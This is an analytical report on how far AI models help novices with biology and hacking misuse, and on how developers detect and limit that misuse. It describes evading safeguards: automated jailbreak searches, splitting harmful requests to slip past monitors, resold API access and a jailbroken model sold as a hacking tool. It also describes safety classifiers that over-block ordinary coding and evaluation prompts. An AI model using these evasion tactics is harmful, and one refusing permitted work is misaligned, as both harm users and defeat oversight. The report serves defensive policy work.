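AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session. AI users also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that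 AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate tasks into one continuous process or hide what they were doing. But a real attacker could study at home, ask other people for help and keep going for longer than eight weeks.

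Experts and experienced forecasters had expected about 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and took part in the trial, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. It also warns that such trials may underestimate how much AI can help people, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it well. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

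### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

The success rate may have been low because laboratory work takes practice that no chatbot can replace, or because the chatbots gave bad advice. Better models would fix only the bad advice, so it is important to know how much each factor contributed.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, a step that requires only a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

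Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). It may be lower for beginners in general, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, a good part of the difficulty was in the computer work rather than the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that older models made. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask.

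Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners, but only about one in 15 of that group finished all three core tasks. Inexperience seems to be a weak barrier to simple laboratory work but, so far, a fairly strong one to reconstructing a virus.

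### Questions and plans on a screen

AI helps novices much more with biology they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with only the internet got about 5% right, and people who also had AI models from 2025 got over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high.

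On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

Yet the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%, so many participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. AI also gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Designing a project is closer to what an attacker needs than answering exam questions, but this result is less reassuring than it might seem because participants had received the key scientific paper and the organisers had accidentally left out part of their instructions.

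Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. They used an AI model to infer this from participants' written comments, so the figure includes anyone who didn't mention safeguards. Exam questions also look less suspicious than a request for help with a weapon, and some participants had experience testing AI models. The result suggests that people could easily get a lot of useful biological information from 2025 models, but it is weak evidence about how a beginner would fare against Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

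The UK AI Security Institute ran a test closer to what an attacker would need, asking non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. The institute scored protocols out of ten, giving less than five to any that lacked an essential component, and checked the scale by having some protocols carried out in a laboratory.

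The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. In the eight-week trial, however, heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells. The two findings may not conflict, because determined people probably ask more questions and also work more carefully. Heavier use could therefore be correlated with success without causing it.

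A reassuring result from November 2026 deserves little weight. The company Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, but it acknowledges that the sample was small, that one outlier affected the results and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

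Because beginners struggle to spot errors, Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals do. A user who is refused knows to try another way, while one who gets a wrong answer may act on it without noticing. About half of the AI users who started the DNA task ended up with the wrong pieces or method, which gives some idea of how well this could work. But a developer that deliberately misled users would also mislead honest scientists whom its classifiers had misjudged, possibly with dangerous results. An attacker could also have software compare answers from several models to look for errors.

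### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

In hacking, a single change of tools turned near-total failure into success. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They asked 157 people, from novices to technically skilled users, to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

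Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates weren't statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, so it may have helped people start more than it helped them finish.

Refusals were more of an obstacle than in the biology study. Half of the people with AI met at least one, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. An automated jailbreak would have spared them this extra work, but probably wouldn't have been enough for them to complete the harder attacks.

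RAND then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

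The researchers operated the agent themselves, so this wasn't a trial of novices. But they did so little that a beginner who can install the software could probably do the same. They describe the prompts as straightforward and the models were publicly available, so it seems nobody needed a jailbreak. Hacking exercises like these are common in training, and a model may have little reason to refuse them.

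The main limitation is that nobody was defending the systems. In a real company, staff or security software might notice the intruder, cut off access and repair the weakness during the attack. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and they point out that AI may be making defenders more capable too. They still think unskilled people will soon be able to break into many systems that lack current security updates, if they can't already. Partial repairs may not help much. In one case, an AI model built on a different model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money.

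### Why the trials disagree

One reason is that a written plan only has to be correct, while laboratory work requires someone to carry out each step, notice when it has gone wrong and often start again. Long projects are harder still because every step has to succeed. If a project has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance at each, the chance of finishing is about 3%. If AI made success at each step 1.4 times as likely, raising it to 70%, the chance of finishing would be about 17%.

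Modest help with each step could therefore add up to a lot. The trial hasn't shown this. Hong and colleagues estimate an increase of only about 1.3 times for all three core tasks together, with wide uncertainty, possibly because the same people tend to do well at every step, so the chances of success at each step don't simply multiply.

The age of the models tested also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons since 2023. In a 2024 biology trial with 15 small groups, access to AI made no significant difference. In a later trial, people with Claude Opus 4 reportedly did 2.53 times as well as people without it. These trials differed in design, so the trend is only suggestive. But most of the evidence from human trials covers models from 2025 or earlier,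 and several more capable generations had come out by December 2026. METR notes that four frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, and it recommends new laboratory trials about every six months.

A beginner using a chatbot has to ask the right question, judge the answer and act on it, and the biology questions show how much can go wrong in those steps. An agent can do most of them itself. RAND's two studies suggest that this makes a large difference in hacking, but the researchers switched to newer models at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using an agent.

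Agents can also take over some biology tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on designing DNA pieces, writing code for laboratory robots and evading the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA. A robot can replace some skill at the bench, but the user still needs access to one, the right materials and a way to do the work the robot can't.

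The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped, but they could check this only for growing cells, and none of their participants had much experience. If the review is right, trials of novices understate how much AI could help the people Anthropic set out to stop, who might have an undergraduate science degree.

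### The barriers left in each field

Jailbreaking a model is nearly the last barrier to hacking poorly defended systems, and easy targets may not require even that. An agent can do the technical work, so the attacker needs little skill and only a computer and an internet connection. The strongest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, can do much more than the ones RAND tested, and a cheap automated jailbreak would give beginners much of that ability.

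The main barrier to attacking a well-defended organisation is probably the people who watch for intrusions and respond to them. Nobody has measured how well a beginner with an agent would do against them. An automated jailbreak would let many more people try, so even defenders who stop most attacks would have more attacks to handle.

In biology, jailbreaking skill is the main barrier to getting good answers and a plausible plan. Novices with AI already do far better than those without it, and strong models keep most of their knowledge when jailbroken. The barriers to carrying out the plan are still mostly practical, because a beginner needs laboratory skills, equipment and materials. The trials that provided a laboratory removed much of that difficulty. Automated jailbreaking alone would therefore probably increase the number of people with a workable plan much more than the number who could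 make a virus.

That protection is likely to weaken because newer models give better advice, agents can do the computer work, and robots can do some of the handling. Obtaining materials may then become the most important barrier, which would make the screening of DNA orders more important. Agents did worryingly well on the test of evading that screening.

Chemistry is harder to judge, because the larger trials covered only biology and hacking. The UK AI Security Institute finds that models outperform experts at troubleshooting chemistry experiments, so a jailbroken model could probably give good written advice there too. A beginner would still have to obtain the ingredients and handle them without getting hurt. It is unclear how much AI helps with that, and the biology results are only a rough guide, since making a chemical takes different skills from keeping cells alive.

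## Banned accounts at Anthropic and the value of account monitoring

If an agent can do most of the technical work of a break-in, a developer's best chance of stopping a beginner may be to monitor their account. Monitoring can work even when a jailbreak gets past every other safeguard, because the failed attempts before it or the requests after it may expose the user. Anthropic has published an analysis of people it caught hacking with Claude.

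### The 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It banned other accounts too, but only these had enough detail to classify.

The researchers matched each account's activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. About two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malware, and 84% had used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it to move between computers inside a breached network. Most of these users were therefore preparing attacks with Claude rather than carrying them out.

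Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much help the model could give, and up to 30 for actual or possible damage. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

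Claude graded each person's technical skill from their prompts and their use of tools. This grade had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in risk. The number of methods a person used predicted risk equally poorly. The highest-scoring account belonged to a spying campaign that used 30 methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. That account stood out because its operators had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

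Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors. They have no comparable correlation from earlier years, so their evidence doesn't establish that this is a change. The scoring also favours this result, because people with little skill earn points for getting a lot of help from Claude. But the analysis is fairly good evidence that beginners can now do work that used to require experience. The median account used 16 methods, which five years ago might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group.

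A monitoring team therefore can't dismiss clumsy users as harmless. It also can't rely on looking for the busiest accounts, because the highest-risk people often used ordinary methods in ordinary amounts.

### The people nobody caught

A sample of banned accounts can't show how many misusers Anthropic missed. It may also misrepresent how closely skill is related to risk. If skilled hackers who plan serious attacks usually avoid detection, the skilled people in the sample would mostly be those doing less serious things, and the relationship would look weaker than it is.

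The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may use open models or other companies' models to avoid its monitoring. The figures therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. They also don't measure jailbreaking, because much of the code that hackers want looks like ordinary programming, and some of the 832 accounts may never have needed a jailbreak.

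A developer could estimate how many misusers it misses by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose automated safeguards find 600 accounts, investigators find 400, and 200 accounts are on both lists. The safeguards caught half of the accounts that investigators found. If the two methods work independently, the safeguards probably caught half of all misusers too, which would make 1,200 in total. The developer would have found 800 and missed 400. But quiet users are likely to escape both methods, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

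A more direct test would have trusted testers misuse the service from ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many accounts lose access. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Constitutional Classifiers doesn't provide this information, because Davies and colleagues used accounts that Anthropic had exempted from bans.

### Skill for sale

A low-skill actor may not need an account if someone else sells the finished service. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim, whom the security company Cato Networks followed on a criminal forum. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a guide to getting past the safeguards on Claude Opus. On 21 June, he returned with a product that used a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 and other software to look for weaknesses in a website. He promised a finished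 report in under ten minutes.

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the first post to 31 March. On either date, Trim took about three months to go from teaching other people to jailbreak Claude to offering them a tool that did it for them.

It isn't clear how well the product works or whether anyone has paid for it. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was still looking for partners to help him make money. People on these forums have reasons to exaggerate. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that someone claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's built-in instructions one day after its release.

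A service like Trim's makes account monitoring less informative, because the buyers never open an account with Anthropic, which sees only the seller's requests. Banning the seller cuts off every buyer, but it doesn't reveal who they are, and the seller can come back with new access. According to Maor, Trim paid a reseller $4 for an API key, a code that lets software use a model and charges the cost to an account.

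The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about such resellers on 24 November 2026, after seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The warning covers both open models and resellers, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from resold access.

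The agency also said that these attacks are noisy and easy to detect. That mainly helps the organisations under attack, which can see the activity on their own networks. A model's developer has a chance to notice the attacks only if the attacker is using its service.

### How many accounts a search would use up

An automated search leaves many failed attempts for monitoring to find, and bans could make it expensive. The number of accounts it would lose is roughly

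accounts used = queries × share flagged ÷ flags allowed per account

The institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. Davies and colleagues report that such attacks trigger many flags, and they recommend monitoring many requests together. If the classifiers flagged half of the queries and Anthropic banned each account after ten flags, the attack would trigger 330,000 flags and use up 33,000 accounts, each lasting about 20 queries.

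At Trim's price of $4 each, those accounts would cost $132,000, while the queries cost about $330. Bans would therefore make the attack about 400 times as expensive, well above the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues assume a novice can spend. To stay within that budget, the novice would have to buy accounts for about 90 cents each.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last row uses 435 requests, the number Anthropic's Anvil needed to find a leak of a model's private reasoning. Finding such a leak is a different task from jailbreaking.

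| Queries | Share flagged | Flags before a ban | Accounts used | Cost at $4 each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 660,000 | 50% | 10 | 33,000 | $132,000 |
| 660,000 | 50% | 3 | 110,000 | $440,000 |
| 660,000 | 50% | 100 | 3,300 | $13,200 |
| 660,000 | 5% | 10 | 3,300 | $13,200 |
| 435 | 50% | 10 | 22 | $88 |

Account monitoring is a strong defence against automated jailbreaking only when the automation is inefficient. If attackers' tools become as efficient as Anvil, bans will add very little to the cost of searching for a jailbreak.

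Stricter limits would help but would also catch more honest users. Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers refused about one request in 2,000. At that rate, an honest customer would reach ten flags after about 20,000 requests, which a busy company's software could send in a short time. A biologist whose work sets off the classifier 5% of the time would reach ten flags after about 200 requests. A fairer system would count flags over a short period, allow for how much the account is used, and have a person review the case before a ban.

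### Whether anyone could get that many accounts

Some organisations have already obtained accounts on this scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The illustrative search would need about 1.4 times as many accounts as the three companies used in total. But one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

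The three companies collected over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account, because most of their requests looked harmless individually. The jailbreak search in the example gets only 20 queries from each account, so it would need new accounts about 33 times as often.

Later figures are smaller. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one group that Alibaba used and 5,380 in a network that Moonshot used. After Anthropic banned the first Alibaba group, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

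A lone novice couldn't easily open thousands of accounts, but might rent them from a network. A developer may therefore learn more about the strength of its bans from the price these networks charge than from the number of accounts it closes. If the price is still $4 after a year of bans, the bans aren't making access much harder.

A banned user doesn't always need to open a new account. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. In such cases, flags accumulate on the victim's account, and a ban punishes the victim. Cancelling the stolen key is better, but an attacker with several more can carry on.

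### After the search is over

Even if the search for a jailbreak sets off many flags, using the finished jailbreak may set off few. The institute's finished jailbreak got past a classifier at least 92% of the time, so a person who needed 40 answers would set off only about three flags. If the developer bans accounts after ten flags, that person's account would stay open.

Many people can also share the cost of one search. If bans raised the price of a jailbreak to $132,000, a seller with 1,000 customers could recover that by charging each of them $132. Bans therefore work best when the developer also repairs the weakness quickly. Flagged queries from the search can help, because they show what the attacker was trying, and the developer can train its classifiers on them before the attacker succeeds.

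Speed matters even more once someone is using the jailbreak. In one hacking case that Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review the next morning would have been too late. A next-day review could still be useful against someone developing a biological weapon, who would probably need help for weeks.

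### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Some people avoid being flagged by splitting a dangerous task into small questions that each look harmless. They then combine the answers themselves or have a weaker model do it.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measured how well this works using Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for generating questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. The paper tested seven models on 50 multiple-choice questions about harmful biology.

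| Model | Correct when asked directly | Best result from an ordinary jailbreak | Best result from split requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting the task helped most against GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best. It also beat the best ordinary jailbreak on o3 and, narrowly, on GPT-4o, but did slightly worse on the other four models. As safeguards improve, more attackers may therefore turn to split requests. The test has limits, since people can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, a real project needs much more than one correct answer, and all of the models were from 2025 or earlier.

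The researchers then tried to detect the attackers by looking at everything a user had asked. Their monitor kept each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together. They scored it by how often it would rate a randomly chosen harmful user as more suspicious than a harmless one, where chance is 50%. Judging requests together raised this score from 71% to 86% with one of the two language models they tested, but only from 76% to 79% with the other.

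This is a real improvement, but 86% is too low for automatic bans, because harmful users are rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are harmful, and a much better monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 harmless accounts, and fewer than one in 100 of the flagged accounts would be harmful. A monitor like this can help narrow down which accounts to review, but someone still has to review them. Brown and colleagues also found that attackers could cause more false alarms by hiding their requests among many harmless ones.

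Anthropic banned a person who was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers in ways meant to avoid European trade controls. It says this kind of activity is hard to identify because price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches all seem mundane.

Looking at all of a user's requests together works only if the developer knows they come from the same person. If someone spreads 40 questions over 40 accounts, a monitor has almost nothing to link them by, unless the accounts share something else. Anthropic linked some of the fraudulent accounts through common payment methods and coordinated timing. Splitting the questions among several companies would be even harder to detect.

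None of this applies to open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Meserole (2026) similarly argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that when rivals train their own models on the answers of frontier models and release them openly, people can use the copied abilities without the original developer's safeguards. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members benefit from stronger action against copying, but the point seems right.

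### Checking who the user is

Identity checks could make bans last longer and connect accounts that belong to the same person. They would also make each new account more expensive. If a convincing false identity cost $50, the 33,000 accounts in the earlier example would cost $1.65 million. But the 22 accounts needed for an efficient search would cost only $1,100, which most serious attackers could afford.

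Anthropic doesn't require identification from every user, but it can when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of its service, and it bans accounts that don't comply. Most honest users therefore don't face the check, but a careful attacker who never looks suspicious avoids it too.

Identity checks can fail even when the documents are genuine. One criminal group in Anthropic's report tricked people into completing real checks and captured their documents and logged-in sessions. Resellers can also return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, including for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

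Identity checks also reduce privacy. People ask AI models about illnesses, legal trouble and political views, and some would stop asking if their conversations were linked to their passports. Thieves would want the records, and governments might demand them. To reduce the danger, a separate company could check the documents and tell the developer only that the user is a real person whom the developer hasn't already banned. The developer could then enforce bans without holding anyone's passport.

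Monitoring conversations creates a similar conflict with privacy. Some business customers use services that promise not to keep their data, which is reasonable for a hospital or a law firm. But the chikungunya service used the same arrangement to hide what its users were asking. A developer could scan requests as they arrive and keep only those that a classifier flags, though this would miss most harmful tasks that are split across several requests.

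### Restricting the strongest models to vetted users

Vetted access applies strict checks only to the most dangerous abilities, so ordinary users don't face them. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but didn't want government control over access to become the long-term default.

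OpenAI also has a permanent programme for people who defend computer systems, which it describes as "an identity and trust-based framework". The programme now has two levels of access, and individual members must verify their identity and use hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login. Approved users get fewer refusals but may not pass their access on to third parties. According to IT Brief New Zealand, some safeguards against requests that could lead to real harm stay in place.

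The great advantage of vetting is that an automated attacker can't get past it by trying many prompts, because it can't send any prompts to a model it has no access to. Vetting also makes bans more effective, because a banned organisation can't easily return as a different one.

This advantage is smaller when a public model has the same underlying abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a complete jailbreak of Fable would give an ordinary customer many of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. Restricting access to Mythos therefore protects those abilities only as well as Fable's safeguards do. OpenAI's first release of GPT-5.6 protected the model's abilities better while it lasted, because no version was open to the public.

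Anthropic's September report is mildly encouraging. Apart from one case of copying, the company found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. But Fable was publicly available for only about two of those nine months, and the report can't include misuse that nobody noticed.

Vetted accounts are also attractive to thieves. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. A hardware key makes a stolen password much less useful, but criminals in the same report also stole API keys and logged-in sessions. Watching vetted accounts more closely than others would help. The developer knows what work it approved, so it can notice if a hospital's security team starts attacking a bank.

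A developer also has to decide whom to leave out. Independent researchers, students and small charities may find it harder than large companies to prove who they are and wait for approval. People outside large organisations make many useful discoveries about software flaws. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Kate Moussouris, who argued that the US restrictions on Fable 5 in June harmed American cyber defence. Those restrictions applied to people who weren't US citizens, but Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were citizens.

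In biology, excluding people by country or employer would stop a lot of legitimate science. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic still concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities, because a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends.

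That conclusion seems right for the most dangerous work, where an expert's questions look the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. It is less convincing for hacking, where there are far more defenders and many need help quickly. A sensible programme would let independent researchers qualify through a sponsor or a record of past work, give reasons when it rejects someone, and allow appeals.

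People blocked by one company can also go to another. The chikungunya service used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the Chinese company Zhipu switched from Fable to models it thought had weaker safeguards. Meserole says that the forum's six members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats. Sharing the names of banned users would make bans more effective, but it would also spread one company's mistakes to the others. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test, isn't a member of the forum.

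## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scale for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, so that governments and developers can agree on which ones justify drastic action. They will need such an agreement if software starts producing new jailbreaks every day.

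### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of vetted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

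On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

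### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have had to infer the government's reasoning. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary by a security practitioner, describes the worry that if a jailbreak can turn a frontier model into a hacking tool, the wrong people could use it to threaten national security.

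That worry was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a good enough jailbreak would give any customer access to them. The government also had to decide quickly. Few people could have known within three days how broadly the technique would work, and restricting the model after a break-in would not undo it.

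Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models, and many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that the particular answers Amazon obtained were harmless, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Anthropic says the vulnerabilities were minor, fairly simple and already known, so this result isn't surprising. A more informative test would apply the technique to software whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic also says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in the report.

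The jailbreak also seems to have got past a safeguard that Anthropic cared about. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's hacking classifiers should block. The list allows some searching for vulnerabilities, especially ones that other models can find, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them. But it treats exploit development as a high-risk activity to block, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. Fable 5 wrote one, so the safeguard failed in that case even if the result was harmless.

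Outside commentators mostly thought the government had overreacted. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive doubts that the fears about Fable 5's hacking abilities were well founded and argues that Amazon's example showed too little familiarity with what AI can already do. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI security flaws, says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that the jailbreak was far from unique. The count of 11 jailbreaks makes it harder to argue that the Amazon report alone justified a shutdown, though it doesn't show how serious any of them were.

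An export control was also badly suited to this problem. Nationality may be relevant to spying by foreign states, but it is a poor guide to whether a customer will misuse a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the directive would have cut off foreign hospitals and security researchers while leaving American criminals with access to Fable 5.

### The new classifier and its price

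The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

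The improvement also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8 after the user is notified. Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding as benign work that its classifiers aren't meant to block at all, so the repair caused more false positives in the work the company most wants to allow.

False alarms were already a problem before the suspension. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or switched to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it switched every time. Resilient Cyber reports that Fable 5 also switched to Opus 4.8 when asked for recent research on jailbreaks.

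One such repair may be worth making even if it blocks some ordinary coding. But if each new jailbreak led to another classifier that blocked a little more, Fable 5 would gradually become much less useful to programmers. Defenders would also lose more and more help with finding and fixing the flaws that attackers look for.

### How the severity scale works

Anthropic's dispute with the government was partly about terminology, because there was no accepted way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

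The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Help that weaker models or ordinary tools already give | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
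| Breadth | How many hacking tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | A technique that is already public |

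If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

The baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given attackers a great advantage, but one that finds it today gives them none because every scanner detects it.

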